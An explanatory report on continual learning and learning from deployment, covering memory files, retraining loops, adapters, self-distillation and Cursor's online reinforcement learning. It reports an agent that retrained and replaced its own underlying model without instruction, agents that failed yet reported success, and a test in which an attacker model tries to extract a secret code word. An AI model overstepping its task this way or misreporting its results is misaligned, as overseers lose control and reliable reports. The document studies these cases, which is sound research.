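# Could AI systems that learn from their own use become many programs that keep improving?

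## What exactly is being asked?

Most AI models stop learning before anyone uses them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training that ends before release, and nothing its users do afterwards changes the model itself. People keep learning as they work, so a new editor or nurse is usually much better after a year than in the first week. Researchers disagree about whether software will come to improve in that way. If it does, there might be one such program or a great many.

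In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) He rated the results five out of ten, but was more bothered that the models never got better, however he reworded the instructions. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a longer set of written instructions.

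Models were much weaker in mid-2025 than in late 2026, but the complaint still applies. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise, that developers train a language model once and then freeze it.

### From training to release

A language model is a network of simple units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Training begins with random weights. The network makes a prediction, an automatic procedure measures the error, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network does something useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes learning as a model updating its weights. Developers save the weights during training, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*.

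*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford AIGI, a group that studies AI governance, summarizes the process as four steps in a fixed order: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A *frozen model* is one whose weights no longer change while it is in use. Freezing makes testing simpler because evaluators examine the same checkpoint that users will get. The company then loads that checkpoint onto many machines. Each running copy is an *instance*, and *deployment* is the period in which instances do real work for users.

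Oxford AIGI illustrates the cycle with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot is trained in January, so it has no information about a software library that appears in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Eventually the developers gather feedback, then train, test and release a second version, which also stops learning once it is trained.

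A frozen model can still adapt within a conversation because it works from a *context*, the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and everything said so far. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 25 novels in its context. Patel found that when he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of a draft and showed a model his versions, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but this adaptation to his style disappeared when the session ended.

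Many products reduce the loss by saving notes and putting them back into the context later. Transformer compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. Notes also leave things out. Patel reports that after a coding tool compressed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to make, because the summary omitted the reason for it. According to Oxford AIGI, an operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

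### Three questions in one

Whether AI systems that learn from their own use could become many programs that keep improving is really three questions, and the answers can differ:

1. Will a program improve lastingly from its own use?
2. Will it go on improving without people designing each step?
3. Will there be many such programs?

The word "lastingly" excludes what Patel saw within a session. *Learning from use* means any lasting improvement a system gains from its work in deployment, whether stored in the weights or in saved notes. *Continual learning* is narrower and means learning new things one after another, in the weights, without losing the old ones.

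An AI system can make a lasting gain from use and then stop improving. For example, an assistant might spend a month learning a law firm's conventions, become clearly more useful, and then stay at that level for years. It would have learned from use, but it would not be a *self-advancing program*, whose ability keeps rising through its own operation without a person designing each improvement.

How many programs there are depends on what one counts. A million people may be using a million instances of one checkpoint, but in terms of learning those instances are one program. They remain one program if the developer trains on the experience of all the instances and gives every instance the result. This is a *pooled learner*, and Patel expects something like it. He argues that models, unlike human workers, could combine what all their copies learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning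 every job in the economy at once.

The alternative is a population of separate *lineages*. A lineage is a series of checkpoints, each trained from the one before. Suppose a hospital and a shipping company start from the same checkpoint, each trains its copy on its own work, and neither passes anything back. There are then two lineages, which may become very different. In practice, two copies belong to separate lineages if lessons learned by one never reach the other. Someone who forecasts "billions of learning AIs" may mean billions of instances of one pooled learner or billions of lineages, and evidence that the first will happen is not evidence that the second will.

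### A scale with four steps

People use the phrase "learns by itself" for models in very different arrangements. The scale below, devised for this report, sorts these arrangements by how much people still decide.

| Step | How the program changes | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The weights stay frozen | Everything, including whether to make another version |
| 1 | People collect data from use and retrain the model | What to collect, how to train, when to release |
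| 2 | An automatic loop retrains the model on data from use | The reward (the score that the loop tries to raise) and the tests for release |
| 3 | The program chooses what to learn and how, and puts the change into use itself | The original design, and any limits they impose from outside |

An ordinary chatbot is at step 0, because its weights stay the same even when a user praises an answer. CodeBot's second version, which developers build from feedback, is step 1. Oxford AIGI also imagines a CodeBot whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months they differ from the weights evaluators tested. That is step 2, because the developers chose what counts as success and the loop updates the weights. Social media feeds are a familiar related case, and Transformer treats them as AI systems that already learn continuously, in a loose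 sense. Among newer products, the code editor Cursor runs a training loop on its users' reactions.

The clearest example of step 3 comes from an experiment in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. A coding agent assigned to fix an application's wrong answers retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent, although nobody had told it to train anything. This was a single repair, so it doesn't show whether a program would keep making such changes and keep gaining from them.

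Step 2 is easily mistaken for step 3. In October 2026 Google researchers described a "sleep" phase in which a model moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the method runs inside a fixed design and under training rules that people wrote, but readers shared the research as an example of a model making itself smarter.

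The experiment by Fan and colleagues falls between the two. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with the usual training methods switched off. The model identified why its answers were failing (many never finished), wrote changes to its weights, tested them, and decided whether to submit the result. The researchers chose the task, the problems and the final check. The best edit made the model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen.

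Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy only rose over eight consecutive sessions. But each session started again from the original weights, so these were eight separate attempts at a first improvement. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family fared worse, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. We therefore can't tell from a program's place on the scale whether it gets better, only who is steering.

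The scale refers to changes in weights, so a frozen model with a growing file of notes stays at step 0, even if the notes improve its work. A self-advancing program need not be at step 3. A step 2 system also qualifies if its ability keeps rising, because the loop produces each improvement even though people designed it.

### Improvement that needs no users

AI can also improve AI without learning from use. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault in a small language model by adjusting its weights directly. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose sixfold, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The repair used no customer's work. The model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues also improved itself without learning from deployment,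 because its practice problems came from a prepared collection.

People often confuse AI doing AI research with AI learning on the job because both can produce a better model, but claims about them need different evidence. A laboratory whose AI agents doubled the pace of its research could go on releasing frozen models indefinitely, and an assistant could learn a company's habits very well without helping to design its successor. Patel argues that even if models never rapidly build smarter successors, models that learn while doing jobs all over the economy and share what they learn might still bring something like an intelligence explosion.

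The two routes overlap when an AI agent works in an AI laboratory. Its daily work is research, which may produce a better successor. Whether the agent itself becomes more skilled through that work is a separate question.

### Where the questions come from

The hope that a program might improve through running is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, then being planned in Britain, Alan Turing imagined instructions that could modify themselves. They might eventually change beyond recognition and still produce the results their builders wanted, but more efficiently. The machine would be like a pupil who had learnt much from his master but "added much more by his own work". Turing was thus asking about both lasting improvement and improvement that nobody had designed. He said that letting a machine alter its instructions made learning from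 experience possible, but that "this of course does not get us very far".

Three years later he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Experimenters would teach one such "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another. People would still design each machine, but its content would come from teaching and experience. He also asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above its critical size, so that one idea from outside would set off a growing number of others. This is an early version of the question of whether improvement continues by itself.

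By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a working case. His checkers program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it found with a sum of the form

c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

in which each *t* measures a feature of the board and each *c* sets how much that feature counts. The *c*'s play the part of weights. As a game went on, the program compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now reached by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour gained influence; if it was lower, they lost some.

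The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after every move. Beta kept its scoring fixed during a game and took over Alpha's when Alpha proved stronger, so the pair formed a single lineage. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program.

That showed, for one board game, that a program can improve lastingly from its own play. The result was more mixed on whether a program can improve without a designer. Samuel's program belongs at step 2, because he fixed the goal, supplied the list of 38 features from which the program picked its 16, and wrote the rule by which Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. He wanted the program to invent its own features but had no satisfactory way to make it do so. In the first 28 games the program learned fast but erratically, partly because opponents'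 bad play misled it, and Samuel had to find and correct the faults himself before the next series.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, with ultraintelligent machines designing all later machines. He thought it more probable than not that the first would be built before the end of the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). His argument concerns whether improvement can continue without human designers, and it applies equally to one such machine or a thousand. It doesn't require learning from use, because each machine could design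 a better successor even if it were frozen once built.

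## How can a program learn from its own use?

A model must store what it learns from its work either in text that it will read again or in its weights. Changes to the weights last without anyone supplying the text again, but they take more work to make and are harder to undo than text, which is quick to write and easy to delete. The table starts with the method that changes the program least.

| Method | What it keeps | Where | Who benefits | How to undo it |
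|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within the context | The session so far | The working memory of one instance | The user in that session | End the session |
| Notes, skills and memory files | Written lessons, or records of past work | Files outside the model | Anyone whose sessions load the files | Edit or delete the file |
| Retraining on usage logs | Patterns from many users' conversations | The shared weights | Everyone who uses the next version | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
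| Adapter | Patterns from one user's or firm's work | A small set of extra weights | That user or firm | Unload the adapter |
| Self-distillation | What the model worked out during a session | The shared weights or an adapter | Everyone who uses those weights | Return to earlier weights |

### Learning within the context

A language model handles text as a series of *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For every token it reads, it computes a batch of numbers and keeps them in a store called the key-value cache. The model uses this cache in each new prediction, so its answers change even though its weights stay the same.

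In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a model solved 5.3% of 749 software repair tasks on a single try, and 76.4% when its context included the record of its own earlier attempts at the same task. Those records typically ran to more than 80,000 tokens and included a successful attempt, so part of the gain came from looking up the answer. The model loses the entire gain when the record is no longer in its context.

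Could a company simply keep everything in the context? In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much room a token takes up in the cache and in the weights. He uses Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its cache grows by about 320 kilobytes with every token. Each weight takes up 16 bits and Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for

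70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, the cache uses roughly 35 million times as much storage per token.

Keeping a career's worth of experience in the context would take a lot of memory. The weights of Llama 3 70B fill about 140 gigabytes. At 320 kilobytes per token, one user's cache would outgrow them after roughly 440,000 tokens, and every user needs a separate cache. Engineers have found ways to compress the cache, so a newer model may need much less memory per token. The weights are also too small to hold their training text word for word, so training has to compress it and keep mostly what many texts have in common.

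The 35-million-fold gap is a difference in storage, and it does not show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context as in training. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which token came next. Nearly all of the 320 kilobytes consists of working values that the model computes from the text and its own weights. The 0.075 bits is an average, so a rare fact may take up far more, and the thousandth copy of a legal notice may take up almost nothing. Patel cites the gap while arguing that models learn efficiently in context and wastefully through training. He may be right, but only a measurement of learning can settle that.

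### Notes, skills and memory files

The simplest way to make a lesson outlast the session is to write it down. After a task, an *agent* (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) has a record of what it did and some feedback on how it went. It turns these into a lesson and saves it in a file for later sessions. The lesson may be a one-line insight, a *skill* (instructions for one kind of task), a workflow or the raw record itself. *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 test of such systems, includes a notepad that the model updates at every turn and a "playbook" that grows after each task.

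In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) use one model to attempt tasks and a second to read the records of those attempts and rewrite the first model's standing instructions. In a family of maze tasks, a useful instruction might be to avoid going down the same path twice. The researchers prefer written instructions because the first model needs no retraining, a handful of attempts can be enough, and people can read what the system has learned. They also trained the second model, rewarding it when the first did better on the same tasks under the new instructions. On most kinds of task not included in its training, the second model wrote better instructions than an untrained model did.

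An agent's performance also depends on when it consults its notes. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received past experience at the start of a task, at every step, or only when they asked for it. Agents that asked for it performed best across four memory systems and seven models.

The notes that agents write for themselves are often poor. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), skills that agents drew from working experience did help, but the best method closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having human-written ones. The two benchmarks use different tasks and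 ways of writing skills, so they don't settle whether an agent's own notes help on average, but in both, people wrote much better ones. In *SkillLearnBench*, further rounds of revision helped mainly when feedback came from outside, and agents that relied on their own judgment of their work did not keep improving.

Notes can also get worse the longer an agent maintains them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory. They had the model write general lessons from the correct solutions and update those lessons after every puzzle. After ten passes through the set, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from repeated rewriting.

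The researchers then gave a coding agent full control over its memory and ran it for 400 steps with different models inside. These are its accuracies on puzzles of the same kind:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with a higher score than it would have had without memory. The two models that scored highest with memory lost about half as many points from their peak as the other two. This may mean that the problem shrinks as models improve, but four models are too few to be sure.

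Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to how a model generalizes. The model groups tasks that only look alike, drops the condition under which a rule holds, or fits its rule too closely to a narrow set of examples. The next rewrite starts from the faulty rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a longer loop, in which a faulty rule changes how the agent behaves, that behavior produces new records, and the agent draws the same rule from those records again.

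Even a correct lesson can do harm when conditions change. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents stopped checking a tool's results after using it successfully. When the researchers changed the tool without notice, these agents failed but reported success. If the documentation was also incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience.

The failures above come partly from poor upkeep of what the program has saved, and that upkeep can be improved. One remedy is to keep the raw records, which often did as well as the polished lessons in tests by Zhang and colleagues, though they grow without limit. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each new lesson before saving it, using similar tasks, tasks just outside the lesson's intended scope and old tasks. In *SkillOS* (2026), training a separate model to manage the library of skills raised the success rate of frozen agents on simulated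 household tasks by 7.9 to 9.5 points over the same setup without that training.

### Retraining on usage logs

Retraining puts lessons into the weights, where they no longer take up room in the context. The imaginary CodeBot got its second version this way. Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are an unusually well-documented real case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions made between January 2024 and September 2025, beginning with Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven were for internal testing and eight were released to the public.

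Each cycle begins with millions of conversations. Software removes those that fail privacy and safety filters, drops near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample so that the most popular ones don't dominate. Hired annotators then compare pairs of replies and rewrite bad ones. From their choices the team trains a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict which reply an annotator would choose:

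probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. The team then trains the chat model to write replies that score well, and tests candidate models on a random group of users before the general release.

In week-long trials, seven of the eight public versions increased how much people used the characters. The largest gains were 8.8% in Meta's measure of the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its measure of depth. Engagement is a doubtful measure of ability, because people may talk longer to a model that flatters them. But later versions also got better at following instructions, with the share they followed rising from 59.2% to 84.8%.

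People did much of the steering in every cycle, so the system is at step 1 on the scale of self-direction. Nie and colleagues tried to learn directly from users' behavior, such as whether they gave a thumbs-up or kept talking, but found these signals noisy. They ended up using only two, and only to help choose training examples. The annotators' preferences remained the main guide.

The result is a pooled learner, so even people whose conversations contributed nothing get the new version. If Meta returns to the previous checkpoint, it discards everything the new version learned, good and bad.

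### Adapters for one user or firm

A developer cannot sensibly train one shared model to follow two law firms' conflicting house styles. The developer can instead leave the shared weights unchanged and add a small correction, called an *adapter*, for each customer.

The weights of a language model sit in large grids of numbers. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the correction to a grid *W* is the product of two much narrower grids, *B* and *A*. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the model then computes with

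W + BA.

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 262,144 weights, one sixty-fourth as many as *W*. Training changes only the weights in *A* and *B*. A server can hold one copy of the shared model and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. Unloading the adapter restores the original model exactly.

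Two firms with their own adapters benefit from the same original training, but neither gets what the other's adapter has learned, so their programs are separate lineages. An adapter also works only with the checkpoint it was trained to correct. When the developer replaces that checkpoint, the firm generally has to train a new adapter, which it can do only if it has kept its records.

An adapter stores changes but doesn't determine what they should be. One user's sessions contain little data compared with ordinary training. Patel observes that the products that had so far learned continuously from use had all learned the same thing from millions of users, and he had seen none that learned different things for different people. To build one, a firm would need a way for the program to learn a lot from a few sessions.

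### Self-distillation

Training the model on the transcript of the session is the obvious approach, but it works badly. When Gou and colleagues tried it on their 749 repair tasks, success without the transcript in context rose only from 5.3% to 8.0%. A transcript is full of dead ends, and the model learns to reproduce those too. Patel remarks that people don't get better at a job by memorizing every day of it word for word.

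Self-distillation aims at the behavior that the session produced. It relies on the fact that a model with a long session behind it already behaves differently from the same model starting fresh. In its usual form it works like this:

1. The model does some work and builds up a context *c*, containing its mistakes, the user's corrections and the results.
2. The training program sets up the model in two roles. The *teacher* sees a question *x* together with the context *c*. The *student* sees only *x*.
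3. The student writes an answer *y*.
4. At each token of that answer, the program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens.
5. It adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. After many questions, the student goes into use without *c*.

The gap between the two sets of probabilities is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the student's own answers it is

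D = Σ p(y | x) × ln [ p(y | x) ÷ p(y | x, c) ],

where p(y | x) is the student's probability for an answer, p(y | x, c) is the teacher's, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all possible answers. *D* is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Take an assistant that dates contracts for a law firm. During a session, a lawyer tells it that the firm puts the day before the month. The next contract could carry the date in three ways, and the probabilities here are invented:

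| Answer | Student | Teacher | Contribution to *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2027 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) = −0.28 |
| March 5, 2027 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.10) = 1.36 |
| 2027-03-05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.10) = 0 |

The total is 1.08. Before training, the student writes "March 5, 2027" seven times out of ten. The teacher gives that answer a much lower probability, so training makes it less likely and "5 March 2027" more likely. Suppose that the student's probabilities are later 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. *D* has then fallen to 0.16. If *D* reaches zero, the student dates contracts just as the teacher does, although it was never given the lawyer's instruction.

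This method doesn't require anyone to grade answers. In reinforcement learning, a score indicates whether an attempt succeeded, and a single score may have to cover thousands of tokens. Here the teacher's probabilities, which come from the model itself, provide a target at every token. That makes the method attractive for ordinary work, such as writing a memo or helping a customer, where good results are seldom scored. Google's "sleep" phase has a similar aim, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) lists many related methods for continual learning.

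The lack of a score is also a weakness, because the divergence measures only agreement with the teacher, and any wrong lesson the teacher has drawn is passed on. Suppose the lawyer misspoke and the firm really puts the month first. Every number in the table would be the same, and training would lower *D* from 1.08 towards zero just as smoothly, but the assistant would get steadily worse at its job. After training, nobody could correct the mistake by finding and deleting a note.

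*Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Meta that ran ten rounds of self-distillation on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The teacher had access to the outcome of each attempt and to what had happened in similar tasks. The smaller model's success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 62.9% to 76.6%, while its accuracy at answering questions through web-style searches barely changed. In a separate run on the household tasks, the latest student replaced the teacher after every round. The success rate rose to 80.3% in round seven, then fell to 39.4% in round nine and to zero in round ten.

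This was a single run, but because of it they decided to stop updating the teacher as soon as benchmark results declined. This safeguard used an outside score, although the training step did not.

### Whose answers should the training use?

In the steps above, the student writes the answers. Alternatively, the teacher can write them, and the student learns to imitate them. Who writes the answers affects what a program can learn from its use.

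Gou and colleagues compared the two on a pair of text adventure games. They measured how much of the benefit of having the experience in context survived once it was only in the weights:

(score after training − score with no experience) ÷ (score with experience in context − score with no experience).

The student kept 96.7% of the benefit in one game and 98.4% in the other when the teacher wrote the answers, but only 9.1% and 0.4% when the student wrote them. The researchers think this is because the student, without the experience, almost never stumbled on the good moves learned from it. The teacher can correct a student only at points the student reaches. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern, with training on the student's own answers becoming much less effective as the student's starting accuracy fell.

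Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. Training on the student's own answers led to better play in a small grid game and did less damage to the model's general ability to follow instructions. The choice of games probably explains the difference. The grid game has four possible moves, so even a poor player often tries the right one. In a text adventure, the winning command may be a sentence that the untrained model would never write. If so, training on the student's own answers works well for improving skills a model already partly has, but poorly for teaching it entirely new ones.

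Gou and colleagues raised success on the 749 repair tasks to 51.4% when the teacher wrote the answers, a gain equal to 64.8% of the benefit of having the records in context. The model had gathered its experience on those same tasks. On 494 tasks it had never seen, success nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.8%, but remained low.

### Online Experiential Learning

Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft, built self-distillation into a complete loop. The system saves records of the deployed model's work. On the developer's servers, the same model reads these records one at a time and adds to a list of lessons. The developer then trains the lessons into the weights by self-distillation, with the list as the teacher's extra context, and deploys the new model, which produces the records for the next round.

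"Deployment" in the experiments meant playing two small games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes one box onto a target on a six-by-six grid. Nobody told the models the rules, so they had to work them out solely from descriptions of what each move had done, such as hitting a wall. The models were small ones from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights.

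The smallest model reached the goal in 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at the start. This rose to 23.8% with its lessons in context, and to 31.1% after training them into the weights. On Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights went from 7.5% to 18.2% with lessons in context, and to 21.4% after one round of training. Using the raw game records in place of lessons resulted in only 7.8% after training.

Training the notes into the weights thus worked better than using the notes directly. The researchers think this is because training applied the lessons to many new game positions, from which the student could generalize. The smallest model reached only 22.7% with lessons from the 4-billion-weight model and did better with its own, so a weaker player can't always use a stronger one's advice.

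The loop ran for two or three rounds, depending on the experiment, and pass rates were still rising in the last one. The smallest model also needed less reasoning, and its answers were about 30% shorter by the third round. These results are evidence that gains can continue from one round to the next, but they are little evidence of what would happen by the tenth. Other self-distillation loops have run longer. Gou and colleagues ran five rounds on six text adventures, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds and ended with a clear gain on the household tasks, though progress was uneven. They stopped updating the teacher once results declined, and in the run without that safeguard, the gains collapsed after round eight.

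One of the printed examples of lessons from Sokoban says that the player must reach the square marked O, which is actually where the box has to go. Another describes the box as an obstacle. The model's play still improved, perhaps because other advice in the list, such as checking for walls before moving, was sound. But no step of the loop would have caught the error, and a system that misunderstood a company's goals in this way could become more efficient at pursuing the wrong ones.

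### CLaaS

Online Experiential Learning gathers a large batch of records, from 1,280 or 6,400 games, before each update. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", is designed to learn while the work is going on. A customer's software sends requests to it as it would to any chat model, and the model changes as it answers.

Many reinforcement learning methods have the model try the same task several times and favor the better attempts. In live use, a program meets each situation only once, because customers will not repeat a conversation to help train it. CLaaS therefore learns from single attempts. One processor answers requests while another trains an adapter. Each attempt goes into a store, from which the trainer draws 32 at a time. Because experience is scarce, an attempt can stay in the store for up to 50 updates, which lets the trainer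 use it more than once. The server loads the revised adapter without stopping.

The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The model had to obey a set of rules, such as never revealing a code word, while another model tried up to three times to trick it into breaking one. The attacker learned from its failures. Qwen3-8B faced 100 scenarios in sequence, in five groups of 20. Before any learning, it kept to the rules 27.2% of the time.

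| Method | All scenarios, after the last group | Groups not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| Past feedback in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are forms of online reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights using rewards computed from live use. In self-distillation, the teacher was a slowly updated average of the student and could also read the feedback on each attempt. The second column of results measures learning better because it covers scenarios the model had not trained on. Putting past feedback in the context had almost no effect. The attacker had to find only one weak spot, while the defender had to satisfy every rule at once, and each scenario had a new combination of rules.

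CLaaS made one pass through the five groups, and the researchers repeated this nine times with different orders and training runs. Much of the benefit for later groups appeared within the first 20 scenarios. The model was far better at the end than at the start, but 100 scenarios are too few to tell whether it would have kept improving over thousands. When the trainer reused old attempts with REINFORCE++, performance improved as it kept them for up to 25 updates but collapsed when it kept them for 50. Self-distillation still improved performance at 50.

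The feedback in this test was also better than most jobs provide. Each scenario came with a small program that checked the answer against the rules, and the teacher received the result. Self-distillation can in principle work without such a program. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace it with signals from the work itself, which would be closer to the feedback an assistant in a law firm gets.

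## Do any products already improve from their use?

At least one product, the code editor Cursor, has improved from its use. In 2025 and 2026 its developers used online reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of two of its models according to how programmers reacted to their output, and both models then did measurably better with users. The published gains are small, and people had to repair the process when it went wrong. ChatGPT also adapts to its users, but OpenAI describes it as doing so through a system of notes, which doesn't require changing the model's weights.

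### Cursor Tab

Tab is the autocomplete feature in Cursor, a code editor. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a small model predicts the next change to the code. The editor may show this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

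An unwanted suggestion is worse than none because it distracts the programmer. Sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will do next, and then it should suggest nothing. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked the suggestion if the score was under 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

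Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance earns −0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. One with a 60% chance earns 0.35. Making a suggestion and showing nothing earn the same at 25%, so a model that maximizes this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is higher than that. Nobody has to tell the model what *p* is, but people set the threshold when they choose the rewards. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%, and the editor would interrupt less often. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions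 elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method. In any state of the code *s*, the model gives each possible action *a* a probability π(a | s), where an action is a particular suggestion or none. The training program moves the weights in the direction

average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a) ],

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. After an acceptance the program makes the same suggestion more likely in similar code, and after a rejection it makes it less likely. With the rewards above, an acceptance pushes three times as hard as a rejection.

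The formula works only if the average covers actions the current checkpoint takes. Suppose an old checkpoint almost never suggested deleting a whole function, and an update makes such suggestions common. The old records contain hardly any reactions to them, so the training program cannot use those records to determine whether the update was an improvement. Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and see what programmers do. In September 2025, it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, while most developers released new models every few months.

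The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from Tab making fewer suggestions that programmers would reject. That helps programmers concentrate, but the figures do not show that Tab had become better at writing code.

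### Composer

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes changes across a whole project. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a live training loop for it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software turns the programmers' reactions into rewards.
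3. The training program calculates a change to all of the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer on simulated programming tasks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live sessions involve real users, who make vague requests and change their minds.

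Cursor tested the method on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, by giving different users different checkpoints. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a share of 80% would have risen to about 82%.

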